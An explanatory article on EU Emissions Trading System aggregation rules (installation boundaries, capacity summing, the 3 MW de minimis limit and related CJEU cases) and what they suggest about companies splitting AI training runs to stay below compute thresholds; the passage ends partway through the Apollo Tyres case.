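# Aggregation rules in EU emissions trading and the splitting of AI training to stay below compute thresholds

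## Why thresholds invite splitting, and what is measured in each field

An aggregation rule determines which parts of an activity a regulator adds together before comparing the total with a legal threshold. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), the European Union's market in permits to emit greenhouse gases, has a well-developed rule that treats a plant with many small boilers like a plant with one large boiler. Some recent laws set thresholds for AI models based on the amount of computation used to train them. A company that wants to avoid such a law might divide the training among several runs, companies or computing clusters. Whether the EU ETS rule can guide the response to this kind of splitting depends first on what each field measures.

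### What the EU ETS requires of a plant

The EU ETS is a cap-and-trade system. The cap limits the total amount of greenhouse gas that the plants and operators in the system may emit, and it falls each year. An allowance is the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Companies buy most allowances at auction, get some free and trade them with one another, so a company that can cut its emissions cheaply has a reason to do so and sell the allowances it no longer needs. The system started in 2005. By 2023, emissions from European power stations and industrial plants were about 47% below their 2005 level, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the system part of the credit.

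The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), amended many times since, places the duties on the operator, the person who runs or controls an installation (roughly, one plant; a site may hold several). No installation may carry out a listed activity unless its operator holds a greenhouse gas permit, which the authority grants only if satisfied that the operator can monitor and report emissions. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes the yearly cycle. The authority approves a monitoring plan before the monitoring period begins. The operator then tracks emissions through the calendar year, has an accredited verifier check the report, and submits it by 31 March of the next year. By 30 September the operator surrenders one allowance for every tonne emitted. An operator who surrenders too few pays 100 euros for each tonne not covered, a figure that rises with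 inflation, and still owes the missing allowances the following year. The authorities also publish the operator's name.

A plant that burns fuel generally falls under the EU emissions trading system only if its total rated thermal input exceeds 20 megawatts (MW). Rated thermal input is the maximum rate at which a unit, such as a boiler or a turbine, can take in fuel energy. Many other industries have their own thresholds, most of which are also based on capacity, such as 500 tonnes a day for cement clinker from rotary kilns or 20 tonnes a day for glass.

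The argument for leaving small plants out is that the effort of a permit, an approved plan and a yearly verification shrinks much less than emissions do as plants get smaller. Below some size, the paperwork costs more than the reductions are worth. The Directive grants further relief for the same reason. Member states may exclude an installation that emitted less than 25,000 tonnes in each of three years and, if it burns fuel, has a rated thermal input below 35 MW, provided that other measures achieve equivalent reductions. Below 2,500 tonnes, they may exclude it without requiring equivalent reductions. Small airlines may work out their emissions with an official tool and skip the separate verification.

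Small plants will eventually face a carbon price too. A second system, ETS2, is to cover fuel burned in buildings, road transport and small industry. Trading is due to begin in 2027 or 2028, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS*, a law firm's summary of the current reform. ETS2 regulates the businesses that release the fuel for consumption, which are far fewer than the boilers that burn it. An operator who had split a plant to stay below 20 MW would then pay for carbon through the fuel bill, at the ETS2 price.

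The Commission proposed that reform in July 2026, and it is still under negotiation. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) lists among the main changes a cut in the size threshold for several types of ship from 5,000 gross tonnage to 400, partly so that different kinds of ship compete on equal terms. It lists no change to the 20 MW threshold. Parliament and Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, hope to agree by the first quarter of 2027. In mid-November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported on a leaked compromise text.

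### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, by running enormous amounts of data through it. A training run is one continuous job of this kind. It takes place on a cluster, a set of AI chips networked to work on one job. The developer is the person or company that trains the model or has it trained. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The figure in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, or a one followed by 25 zeros.

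FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster and is easily confused with FLOP, which measures an amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

The article gives six reasons for basing legal duties on training compute. The most important is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's errors decline predictably as its training compute, data and number of parameters grow together, a pattern described by scaling laws. Performance on practical tasks generally improves too, though less smoothly. Compute is also indispensable to training and easy to quantify. Developers can estimate it beforehand, because they have to budget for it,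 and outsiders could check it afterwards. The last reason, which also supports the 20 MW threshold, is that a high threshold spares small companies, universities and individuals, because training on this scale is expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the cost of GPT-4 at "much more" than 100 million dollars.

Training compute, however, is a much looser proxy for danger than fuel is for carbon dioxide. A cubic metre of natural gas yields nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it is burned, but the capability gained from a given number of FLOP varies. Research cited in the article found that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months, and that some refinements made after the main training run are equivalent to a more than twentyfold increase in compute. The article therefore treats a compute threshold only as a filter for selecting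 models for closer scrutiny.

### Threshold splitting

Threshold splitting means dividing an activity so that each part stays below a limit that the whole would exceed. For example, if banks must report every transfer above 10,000 euros, a customer can move 27,000 euros without triggering a report by sending 9,000 on each of three days. Investigators call this structuring, and the term is also used in AI policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions "structuring techniques or outsourcing" as ways to avoid a compute threshold, along with a proposal to catch them by monitoring computing below the threshold.

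Splitting is attractive because crossing a threshold triggers the full obligation at once. Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of fuel energy. A gas-fired plant of exactly 20 MW that runs at full load for 8,000 hours a year therefore emits about 32,000 tonnes, and its operator owes no allowances under the EU ETS. A 21 MW plant on the same schedule emits about 33,600 tonnes, and its operator owes an allowance for every tonne, including the first 32,000. If an allowance costs 70 euros (a round figure for illustration), the extra megawatt adds about 2.4 million euros a year in allowance costs, before any free allowances. The operator could avoid this bill if the plant counted as two plants of 10.5 MW.

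Some operators, however, prefer to be in the emissions trading system. If an installation falls to 20 MW or less because it changed its production process to cut emissions, the European Union's Directive lets the operator stay in the system until the end of the current five-year period or the next one. Free allowances probably explain this option, since a plant that has cut its emissions may receive more allowances than it needs and can sell the rest. A developer who crosses a compute threshold gets no such reward, only duties and, at best, some reputation for having accepted them.

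An aggregation rule removes the gain from splitting by counting the parts together. In the EU ETS, five 5 MW boilers in one installation count as 25 MW. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that compute thresholds for AI are hard to circumvent in any case, because a developer cannot easily reduce training compute without losing capability. This is a good argument about developers who use less compute, but it does not apply to a developer who performs all of the computation and divides it only on paper, among several runs or companies, because the total compute and the resulting capability may be unchanged.

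### Capacity and accumulated total

Rated thermal input is the capacity of a piece of equipment. It is fixed when a boiler is manufactured and stays the same whether or not the boiler is ever used. Training compute is a running total of how much equipment has been used, so it starts at zero and grows with every hour of training.

A 25 MW gas boiler running at full load burns 25 megawatt-hours of fuel an hour and emits about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In a year, it emits about 40,000 tonnes if it runs for 8,000 hours, and only about 2,000 if it serves as a backup and runs for 400. Its capacity exceeds the 20 MW threshold in both cases, but its yearly emissions are above the 25,000-tonne limit for optional exclusion in the first case and below even the 2,500-tonne limit in the second.

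The EU ETS thus uses both kinds of quantity. Capacity determines which fuel-burning plants are covered. Emissions determine how many allowances each plant must surrender and which smaller plants a member state may choose to exclude. For airlines, the Directive uses totals to decide coverage as well. A commercial airline is exempt if its flights emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year, or if it operates fewer than 243 flights in each of three consecutive four-month periods. A threshold on training compute resembles the airline rule more closely than the rule for fuel-burning plants, because it also applies to a total.

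It is tempting, all the same, to pair the boiler with the training run. The proper pairs are these:

| | EU ETS | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Rated thermal input, in MW | Cluster capacity, in FLOP per second |
| Accumulated total | Yearly emissions, in tonnes | Training compute, in FLOP |

The two totals even share their arithmetic. An operator who calculates emissions multiplies activity data (the fuel burned, say) by an emission factor and by an oxidation factor, which corrects for carbon that fails to burn. A developer can calculate training compute in much the same way:

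training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40% performs 4 × 10^14 operations each second. To reach 10^25 FLOP, it would need 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, which is about 6.9 million hours, or nearly 800 years. Developers therefore spread the work over many chips. The same 6.9 million chip-hours would take about 289 days on 1,000 chips, about 29 days on 10,000 and just under three days on 100,000.

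A small cluster can therefore cross the same threshold as a large one, but it takes longer. A limit on cluster capacity would slow training down, but it would not limit the size of the model that a developer willing to wait could train. A limit on total compute also applies to the small cluster, provided someone tracks the compute used over the full nine and a half months.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that companies renting out chips already bill by the chip-hour. Their invoices therefore supply much of the data needed to calculate training compute, but not the chips' utilisation. At 30% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would take 9.3 million chip-hours, and at 50% only 5.6 million, so an invoice for 7 million chip-hours could belong to a model above or below the threshold. The EU ETS settles such questions with accepted emission factors and accredited verifiers,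 but the article notes that AI still lacks an industry standard for measuring and reporting compute.

Capacities and totals can also be split in different ways. To get under a capacity threshold, an operator must divide equipment, and an inspector can find the boilers at any time, even before they have burned anything. To get under a threshold on a total, a developer can divide either the equipment or the time, for example by stopping a run in March and starting a nominally new one in June. After training, the chips look the same as before, so the evidence is in the records. Yearly emissions are added up from January to December, and the count then restarts at zero. Training compute is counted per model rather than per year, so the count can resume whenever the developer decides to train that model further.

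This makes a threshold on total training compute harder to enforce than one on rated capacity. But developers have to reserve chips for a large run well ahead, so they roughly know the total before the run begins. An authority could ask for that estimate in advance, much as it can read a boiler's capacity from its rating plate before the boiler is used.

Two boilers of 10.5 MW give the same heat as one of 21 MW, but ten unrelated models trained with 10^24 FLOP each are not equivalent to one model trained with 10^25. Splitting a training run is therefore worthwhile only if the parts contribute to the same final model, and an aggregation rule for compute needs a test for whether they do.

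## Drawing the boundary of an installation

Five boilers of 5 MW count as 25 MW only if they belong to the same installation. An authority must therefore decide where an installation begins and ends before adding up capacities.

### The two definitions

Article 3(e) of the EU ETS Directive defines an installation as "a stationary technical unit where one or more activities listed in Annex I" take place. Annex I lists the activities that the EU ETS covers, with their thresholds. The installation also includes "any other directly associated activities" if they have "a technical connection with the activities carried out on that site" and "could have an effect on emissions and pollution".

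An installation has a core, where a listed activity takes place, and may have attachments, such as a fuel store or a pumping station. An attachment belongs to the installation if it is directly associated with the core, has a technical connection to it and could affect emissions, even if it is not a listed activity itself. Article 3(e) does not mention the reasons for a plant's layout, so an authority does not have to prove that the operator meant to avoid the threshold.

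The phrase "technical unit" can mislead, because engineers also call a single boiler or turbine a unit. The EU's law on industrial pollution defines an installation almost identically, and the European Commission's *Commission Notice* (2025) interprets a technical unit in that definition as several elements that work together, such as reactors, tanks, pipelines and monitoring systems. "Stationary" excludes forklifts and similar machinery, but an authority may treat a movable machine as stationary if it works in one place for a long time, as an incinerator for contaminated soil might.

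Article 3(f) defines the operator as "any person who operates or controls an installation", and a person can be a company. Member states may also define the operator in national law as whoever has received "decisive economic power over the technical functioning of the installation". The definition does not mention ownership, so if a company leases and runs a boiler house, the operator is that company rather than its landlord.

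### Site, installation and unit

A site is a location, an installation is a technical whole on that location, and a unit is a piece of equipment within the installation. Article 3(e) of the Directive mentions the site but does not define it. The Commission's notice defines both the site and a further level, the facility, but for a different purpose. It sets out how national authorities are to report pollution to a public EU register, starting in 2028 with data for 2027. It expressly leaves it to other law to determine the boundaries of installations for permitting.

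| Level | In the EU ETS | In the 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The location, which the Directive does not define | The location of one or more related facilities, whoever runs them |
| Facility | No such level | Everything that one operator runs on the site |
| Installation | The listed activity and its attachments under Article 3(e) | A technical unit, or several connected ones, within a facility |
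| Unit | A boiler, turbine or kiln | Closest equivalent: an "installation part", such as a large combustion plant |

The test for a single site is much looser than the test for a single installation. Under the notice, facilities close to one another form one site if they cooperate for a common purpose, and even shared finances or management can be enough. A car factory and the suppliers next door can therefore be on one site without any pipe or conveyor between them, but they would need a technical connection to form one installation under the EU ETS.

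### A listed activity

The boundary starts from an activity in Annex I. For plants that burn fuel, the Directive defines combustion broadly, as "any oxidation of fuels", however the resulting heat or power is used, so a boiler that warms offices is treated the same as one that dries paper or drives a turbine.

The rule can be confusing at first because it is circular. Annex I lists the burning of fuel only in installations above 20 MW, but the authority cannot know the total capacity until it has drawn the installation's boundary. If it tested five 5 MW boilers one at a time, it would find no listed activity and would never ask what is attached to that activity. The sensible order is to treat the burning of fuel as the common activity, establish which boilers belong together, and then apply the Directive's rule for summing their capacities.

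### Direct association and the coal store across the road

The leading case on attachments is *Elektriciteits Produktiemaatschappij Zuid-Nederland EPZ NV v Bestuur van de Nederlandse Emissieautoriteit* (2016), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). EPZ ran a 406 MW coal-fired power plant in the Netherlands that used about 2,500 tonnes of coal a day. It kept the coal for six months to a year in a store about 800 metres away, across a public road. A conveyor belt over the road carried the coal to the plant, where machines ground it to powder for the furnace.

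Coal in storage slowly oxidises, heats up and gives off carbon dioxide. EPZ calculated its emissions from the amount of coal it used, which it worked out as follows:

coal used = coal bought − coal exported from the installation + opening stock − closing stock

EPZ wanted to count the coal that had oxidised in the store as exported, which would have excluded it from the emissions calculation. The Dutch emissions authority refused. Suppose EPZ bought 900,000 tonnes in a year, its stock stayed level and 1% of the coal oxidised in the store. Counting those 9,000 tonnes as exported would have cut the reported emissions by about 22,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth about 1.5 million euros at 70 euros per allowance.

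The Dutch Council of State, which heard EPZ's appeal, asked the CJEU whether the store belonged to the installation. The CJEU first considered whether the store could be an installation on its own. Even if self-heating counted as burning fuel, nothing in the file indicated that the store exceeded 20 MW, so it could belong to an installation only as an attachment to the power plant.

The judges readily found a direct association, since the power plant could not run without coal, and that alone was sufficient. The technical connection between the two activities was further evidence. On what counts as a technical connection, the judges followed Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides. She had proposed that a connection exists if the activity is integrated into the same technical process as the combustion. The conveyor belt and the practical organisation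 of the store met that test. The judges called the 800 metres and the public road "of no relevance". Since the store also emitted carbon dioxide, it was part of the installation. Coal that oxidised there had therefore not left the installation, and EPZ had to count it.

This reasoning makes direct association easy to establish, because nearly everything a plant builds for its own supply is essential to it. It also means that the words "on that site" add little restriction. If a conveyor belt across a public road can join two pieces of land into one site, an operator cannot create a second installation by putting up a fence or placing new boilers on the next plot.

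### What counts as a technical connection

The Commission's guidance on Annex I advises authorities to draw boundaries as broadly as possible. It gives pipelines, conveyors and cables as examples of technical connections, where an interruption would stop production. The interruption test is practical because an inspector can check whether one part of the plant would still work if someone shut the valve or cut the cable, without knowing much about the company.

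The European Commission's *Guidance on allocation for mergers and splits* (2019), however, assumes that moving materials by truck, train or ship does not create a technical connection. It makes an exception for a private road, railway or waterway with no link to the public network, particularly if it was built only to join the two areas and the installation would not function without it. If trucks had brought EPZ's coal along the public road, the store would probably have fallen outside the installation, even though the power plant would have needed the coal just as much.

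A technical test may encourage operators to replace a fuel store's conveyor belt with trucks, but the incentive is weaker for boilers. Two boiler houses that feed the same steam network can back each other up and share pumps, water treatment and staff. To separate them convincingly, the operator would have to cut the network in two and lose much of that benefit. Under a technical test, operators can still split an installation to stay below a threshold, but they have to pay for a real separation, whereas setting up a second company costs almost nothing.

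The 2025 notice, which concerns pollution reporting, grades connections by strength, and a strong connection indicates that two parts form one installation. The criteria are a physical link, such as a pipeline or power line, and operational dependence, meaning that one part needs the other for its core operation. Tanks that feed a chemical plant through pipes have a strong connection to it. A warehouse for finished products may have only a weak one, even on the same site, which would indicate that it is a separate installation.

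Under the notice, an activity can be directly associated with an installation without any fixed physical link, which is a broader test than the Commission applies to trucks in the EU ETS. Authorities should also judge a plant by its stable configuration and disregard temporary arrangements, such as one installation supplying another only when the usual source fails. They could also use this guidance against an operator who disconnects a pipe shortly before an inspection.

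### A possible effect on emissions

EPZ's coal store itself emitted carbon dioxide, but in *Energieversorgungscenter Dresden-Wilschdorf* (2021) the CJEU had to rule on equipment that emits no greenhouse gas. The company, EDW, ran a gas-engine plant in Germany that produced heat and power. Its only customer was a semiconductor factory outside the EU ETS that belonged to another company, Global Foundries.

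According to MRF (2021), a Danish publication that reproduces the whole judgment, the plant made steam and hot water at 80°C. Some of the hot water went straight to the factory. The steam and the rest of the hot water drove absorption chillers, which use heat to produce cold. The chillers sent water to the factory at 5°C or 11°C, and it came back at 11°C or 17°C.

The dispute was about free allowances. The German authority had granted EDW 63,770 in 2014 and another 14,497 after an objection, and EDW sued for 121,013 more. The result depended partly on whether the chillers belonged to the installation. In German law, that depended on the plant's permit under general pollution law, which treated the plant and the chillers as one installation because of the chillers' noise.

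The judges rejected noise as a reason to count equipment as part of an installation, because the EU ETS Directive defines emissions as releases of greenhouse gases, while the EU's pollution laws also cover vibration, heat and noise. The German government argued that EU lawmakers had meant to keep essentially the same definition of an installation in both fields, so that an authority could reuse a boundary it had already drawn. The judges accepted that the Directive requires member states to coordinate the permits issued under the two sets of rules, but held that a procedural rule cannot change which equipment the EU ETS covers.

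They then read the test broadly. An attachment does not have to emit anything, because the Directive requires only an effect on emissions. An authority does not have to measure an actual effect, because the wording is "could have". The gas engines produced part of their heat to meet the chillers' needs, so the chillers influenced how much gas the plant burned. The judges also relied on the purpose of emissions trading. Including the chillers in the boundary gives the operator a reason to make them more efficient, which would reduce the heat they need and the plant's emissions. The judges left it to the Berlin court to verify that the chillers met the remaining criteria.

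On this reading, the emissions test excludes very little, because anything that draws heat or power from a boiler affects how much fuel the boiler burns. That includes the semiconductor factory, which both courts treated as outside the installation. The other tests therefore have to set the limit. The judgment states them more strictly than the EPZ judgment did, using terms from *Granarolo*, an earlier 2021 case about part of a plant that had been transferred to another company. Direct association requires a technical connection that contributes to the integrity of the technical process as a whole.

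Both EPZ and EDW ran plants that were already in the EU ETS, so neither judgment decided whether a plant exceeded the 20 MW threshold. The judgments still apply to that question, because the threshold refers to an "installation" and Article 3(e) defines the word for the whole Directive. A coal store adds emissions and a chiller may change the free allocation, but a chiller that burns no fuel adds nothing to the rated thermal input. An authority checking the threshold can therefore concentrate on equipment that burns fuel.

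### One installation, one operator

The Commission's 2019 guidance adds a requirement that is absent from Article 3(e). For one permit to cover a group of units, they must belong to one site and there must be "one operator per installation". The Directive supports this indirectly by placing the duty to surrender allowances on the operator of each installation, since such a duty works best if a single person is responsible for it. The EU's pollution law defines an operator as someone who operates or controls an installation "in whole or in part", which allows several operators to share one. Article 3(f) defines the term without those words, which also fits the requirement of a single operator.

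On this view, having the same operator is necessary but not sufficient. If a company buys two installations that are far apart, formerly had different operators and share no directly associated activities, the European Commission does not accept them as a merged installation. A company with ten separate 15 MW boiler houses in ten towns owes no allowances for its 150 MW of capacity, because the EU ETS adds up equipment that works together rather than everything the company controls.

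The single-operator requirement is also the weakest part of the boundary, because a contract can change the operator quickly, while the other tests concern pipes, belts and heat flows, which are expensive to change. The guidance is not legally binding, and only the CJEU can settle how Article 3(e) and Article 3(f) fit together when the technical facts indicate one installation and the contracts indicate two.

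### One permit or several

Some member states cover a large industrial site with a single permit, and others divide it among several. In its guidance on Annex I, the Commission declines to define "site" and "operator", the two terms on which such a division usually depends, so the difference remains. The 2019 guidance adds that authorities often decide case by case what a site is, and that neither a fence nor ownership of the land is convincing evidence.

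The Dresden judgment limits this freedom. Germany could still include equipment that emits nothing, but only if the equipment met the criteria of Article 3(e). Its inclusion in the permit was not enough. Two countries may therefore still reach different results for similar plants, and this can determine whether a plant near the threshold is covered.

The operator's effect on the boundary is especially clear in pollution law, which allows several operators to share one installation under a "framework" permit. For reporting purposes, the 2025 notice divides such an installation "virtually" among its operators and leaves the permit intact. One of its examples is a power station with two gas turbines of 100 MW each, a 45 MW boiler and a 10 MW emergency generator. Under one operator, they form one installation of 255 MW. If a second company operates the boiler and the generator, the European Commission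 counts two installations, one of 200 MW and one of 55 MW. Both exceed pollution law's 50 MW threshold for large combustion installations. If the boiler were 35 MW, the second company's installation would have only 45 MW and fall below the threshold, although the boiler would still have to be reported in a separate category for medium-sized plants. Under one operator, the same equipment would count towards a total of 245 MW.

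## Adding up the capacities

Once an authority has drawn the boundary of an installation, it must convert the list of equipment inside into a number to compare with the threshold. Clauses 2 to 5 of Annex I govern this step. Their current wording is in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003). Clause 2 covers production capacities and clause 3 covers the burning of fuel. Clause 4 determines which threshold to use where both a production and a fuel threshold could apply, and clause 5 determines which equipment the permit must include once an installation exceeds a threshold.

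### The order of the decision

Under the rules that apply from 2026, an authority can take the questions in this order:

1. Does the operator use any part of the plant to research, develop or test new products and processes? Clause 1 leaves that part out.
2. Did biomass that meets the EU's criteria cause more than 95% of the installation's emissions, on average, over the preceding five-year period? If so, the whole installation is outside the system.
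3. Does the installation make a product that Annex I lists without a threshold, such as coke or ammonia, or does it exceed the production threshold for a listed product? If so, it is in the system.
4. If not, do its fuel-burning units of 3 MW or more have a total rated thermal input above 20 MW? If so, it is in the system.
5. Which units belong in the permit? Every unit that burns fuel does, whatever its size, except incinerators for hazardous or municipal waste.
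6. Has the member state used one of its options to exclude small installations?

For production thresholds, clause 2 requires adding together the capacities of activities in the same category. A glassworks with three furnaces that can each melt 8 tonnes a day has a capacity of 24 tonnes and exceeds the threshold of 20. There is no minimum size for a furnace, so ten furnaces of 2.1 tonnes a day also exceed it.

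Some industries have no production threshold. Oil refineries and plants that process steel or make secondary aluminium, for example, are covered if their combustion units exceed 20 MW in total, so the authority applies the sum in clause 3 directly.

Under clause 4, if a unit serves an activity whose threshold is not expressed as thermal input, the threshold of that activity "shall take precedence". A glassworks that can melt 25 tonnes a day in a 5 MW furnace is therefore in the system, although it is far below 20 MW. The rule is less clear for a porcelain factory that has 25 MW of kilns but a production capacity of only 60 tonnes a day, below the 75-tonne threshold for ceramics. If precedence means that only the ceramics threshold matters, the factory stays out. However, Annex I also lists the combustion of fuels in installations above 20 MW and makes no exception for ceramics. The wording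 of clause 4 supports leaving the factory out, but an operator who relied on that reading without asking the authority would be taking a risk.

### From "the same site" to "the same installation"

The original *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) added capacities together if "one operator" carried out several activities under the same subheading "in the same installation or on the same site". Directive 2009/29/EC, an amending law of April 2009, removed the references to the operator and the site, so Clause 2 now adds capacities only if the activities take place "in the same installation".

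Removing the shared-site criterion matters most to an operator with separate plants side by side. For example, a company might have two glass furnaces, each with a capacity of 12 tonnes a day, at opposite ends of its land and with no technical connection between them. Under the 2003 wording, the authority would have added the capacities together, giving 24 tonnes, and both furnaces would have been in the system. They now count as two installations of 12 tonnes, and both are outside it. Under the old rule, the authority did not have to decide whether pipes or conveyor belts connected the plants, because a shared site and a shared operator were enough.

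Removing the reference to the operator should have the opposite effect. If two companies each ran one furnace in a single installation, the present clause would add the capacities, whereas the 2003 clause would not have, because no single operator carried out both activities. In practice, the change matters only if equipment run by two companies still counts as one installation, which is uncertain because the Commission requires a single operator.

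According to the Commission's guidance on Annex I, the aim of adding capacities together is to treat plants with equal capacity equally. As a side effect, the rule also discourages operators from splitting capacity to stay below the threshold. It therefore applies just as strictly to a factory that bought its boilers one by one over thirty years as to one that chose small boilers to avoid the threshold.

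The 2003 text had no separate rule for adding up combustion units and no minimum size for them. The 2009 law introduced both, in what is now clause 3.

### What counts as one unit

Under clause 3, the authority adds the rated thermal inputs of all the "technical units" in the installation that burn fuel. (Article 3(e) uses almost the same phrase for the installation as a whole.) The clause's examples include boilers, burners, turbines, furnaces, kilns, dryers, engines, fuel cells and flares. An electric boiler or a heat pump adds nothing to the total, because it burns no fuel on site.

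The list includes both kilns and burners, so it is unclear how to count a kiln with several burners. A kiln with six 2 MW burners could be one 12 MW unit or six 2 MW units. Clause 3 excludes units below 3 MW, so the kiln would count as 12 MW if it is one unit and as zero if it is six.

The Commission's guidance treats the kiln as the unit, so it counts as 12 MW. The burners only heat that kiln. Manufacturers give large kilns many burners to spread the heat evenly. If each burner were a unit, a 60 MW kiln with thirty 2 MW burners would be left out of the sum, while a 12 MW boiler with a single burner would count in full. That would defeat the aim of treating equal capacities equally. The word "burners" in the list still applies, for instance, to a burner that preheats casting ladles and is not part of a larger furnace.

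Boilers are different because each one can make steam while the others are off. Ten boilers connected to the same steam pipe are therefore ten units, even though they supply one factory. Modular boilers, which manufacturers sell as several small boilers in one frame with a shared control system and flue, could count as one unit or several, because the Directive does not define a unit precisely enough. If an authority asked whether each module could work alone, it would probably count the modules separately. An operator could then buy 20 MW or more of capacity in one delivery without adding anything to the sum.

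### The 3 MW limit

The 3 MW limit is a de minimis limit, a size below which a part does not count toward the sum. A unit of exactly 3 MW counts. Without such a limit, an authority would have to find every small heater in a factory before it could decide whether the factory was in the system.

An example from the Commission's guidance shows how the limit interacts with clause 5. An installation has three units of 4 MW, one of 9 MW and eight of 2 MW:

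| Units | Total rated thermal input | Counted towards the threshold | Included in the permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 4 MW | 12 MW | 12 MW | 12 MW |
| One of 9 MW | 9 MW | 9 MW | 9 MW |
| Eight of 2 MW | 16 MW | 0 MW | 16 MW |
| Whole installation | 37 MW | 21 MW | 37 MW |

The authority counts 21 MW, which exceeds 20 MW, so the installation is in the system. Clause 5 then includes the eight small units too, so the operator must monitor their emissions and surrender allowances for them, although their capacity was not counted toward the 20 MW threshold.

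If the operator replaced the 9 MW unit with one of 8 MW, the authority would count exactly 20 MW, and the whole 36 MW installation would fall outside the system. Running on natural gas at full load for 8,000 hours a year, the original installation emits about 59,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 70 euros per allowance, and before any free allowances, the operator would save about 4.1 million euros a year by giving up less than 3% of its capacity.

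The limit also lets an operator stay out of the system altogether. Ten boilers of 2.9 MW have a total rated thermal input of 29 MW, but they count as zero. On the same schedule, they emit about 46,400 tonnes a year, more than the 33,600 tonnes from a single 21 MW boiler whose operator has to surrender allowances. A 12 MW kiln with six 2 MW burners, however, counts as 12 MW and uses more than half of the permitted 20 MW.

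The ten boilers can share a building, a steam pipe, a control room and an operator. The operator does not need to cut a steam network in two or move fuel by truck, because the boilers' counted capacity is zero wherever the installation's boundary is drawn. The main deterrent to this kind of splitting is engineering cost. Ten boilers need ten burners and ten sets of safety controls, take up more room and require more maintenance than one large boiler. Whether these costs outweigh the cost of allowances depends on the carbon price and how many hours the plant runs.

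The weakness comes from applying the limit to each unit without capping the total capacity that can be excluded. A rule for training compute that excluded small runs would have the same weakness if it didn't limit how many of them a developer could exclude.

The Directive required the European Commission to report by 31 July 2026 on the feasibility of lowering the 20 MW thresholds from 2031. A lower threshold would cover more plants with medium-sized boilers, but it would not affect the ten small boilers, which count as zero against any threshold. Lawmakers would have to change the 3 MW limit to cover those.

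Clause 5 applies whichever threshold in Annex I the installation has exceeded. If a glassworks is in the system because of its melting capacity, its permit must also include a 2 MW boiler that heats the furnace hall, even if its units total less than 20 MW. The clause exempts only units that incinerate hazardous or municipal waste. Since 2024, larger municipal waste incinerators have had to monitor and report their emissions without surrendering allowances. Under the July 2026 proposal, they would enter the system from 2031 and owe allowances for all their emissions from 2034, according to Mondaq's *The revision of the EU Emissions Trading System*, a legal summary. If the proposal becomes law, the exception in clause 5 will presumably have to change.

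### Biomass units

Until the end of 2025, the sum also left out units that burned only biomass, even if they used fossil fuel to start up and shut down. Clause 3 no longer contains this exclusion, so a wood-fired boiler of 3 MW or more now counts like any other. Older copies of Annex I still include the exclusion and can lead to the wrong answer.

A sawmill might have a 10 MW wood boiler and a 15 MW gas boiler for cold weather. Under the old rule, the authority counted 15 MW, so the sawmill was outside the system. Under the new rule, the authority counts 25 MW, and whether the sawmill is in the system depends on the 95% test in clause 1, which is applied to the emissions of the whole installation.

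Burning wood releases about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, twice as much as natural gas. If the wood boiler runs at full load for 8,000 hours and the gas boiler for 400, they emit about 32,000 and 1,200 tonnes. Biomass then accounts for about 96% of the emissions, and the sawmill stays outside the trading system. If the gas boiler runs for 1,000 hours instead, it emits 3,000 tonnes, the biomass share falls to about 91%, and the system covers the sawmill. The biomass share is based on the carbon dioxide that the wood actually releases, but when the operator works out how many allowances to surrender, the emission factor for wood that meets the EU's criteria is zero. In the 1,000-hour case, the sawmill would therefore owe about 3,000 allowances a year, all for gas.

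The test uses a five-year average, so one cold winter does not necessarily bring the sawmill into the system. Under this test, coverage depends partly on how the operator runs the boilers, whereas the sum in clause 3 depends only on how much fuel they can burn.

### Backup boilers and permanent limits

Many plants have a spare boiler that runs only when another one fails. In principle, its rated thermal input counts in full. A factory with a 15 MW boiler and an identical spare has a total of 30 MW, even if the two never run together.

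Under Article 27a(3), a member state may exclude reserve or backup units from the system if they ran for no more than 300 hours a year in each of the three preceding years. Hungary's rules still require the authority to count excluded backup units towards the 20 MW threshold. An operator there owes no allowances for an excluded spare boiler, but its capacity can still bring the main boiler into the system.

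The leading judgment on this question is *Apollo Tyres* (C-575/20), which the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2021.270* (2021) reproduces in Danish with a summary and a comment. Apollo Tyres had three steam boilers at its tyre factory in Hungary. Each had a maximum rated thermal input above 12 MW, but software held them to 8.991, 8.791 and 8.962 MW. The company had also installed a mechanism that allowed only two boilers to run at once. The factory's highest possible input under these limits was therefore 8.991 + 8.962 = 17.953 MW.

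Apollo Tyres needed both limits to stay below the threshold. Three boilers at the software settings would have totalled 26.744 MW, and two boilers without the software limit would have totalled more than 24 MW. The company could document its operation with daily boiler logs and gas consumption records. Its operating permit, amended for air quality, also referred to two boilers running at a total of 17.953 MW.

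In March 2020 the Hungarian minister for innovation and technology fined Apollo Tyres 29 million forints, about 81,200 euros, for emitting greenhouse gases without a permit. The minister had added up the boilers' ratings and disregarded the limits. The company challenged the fine, and a Budapest court asked the CJEU whether such limits should affect the total.

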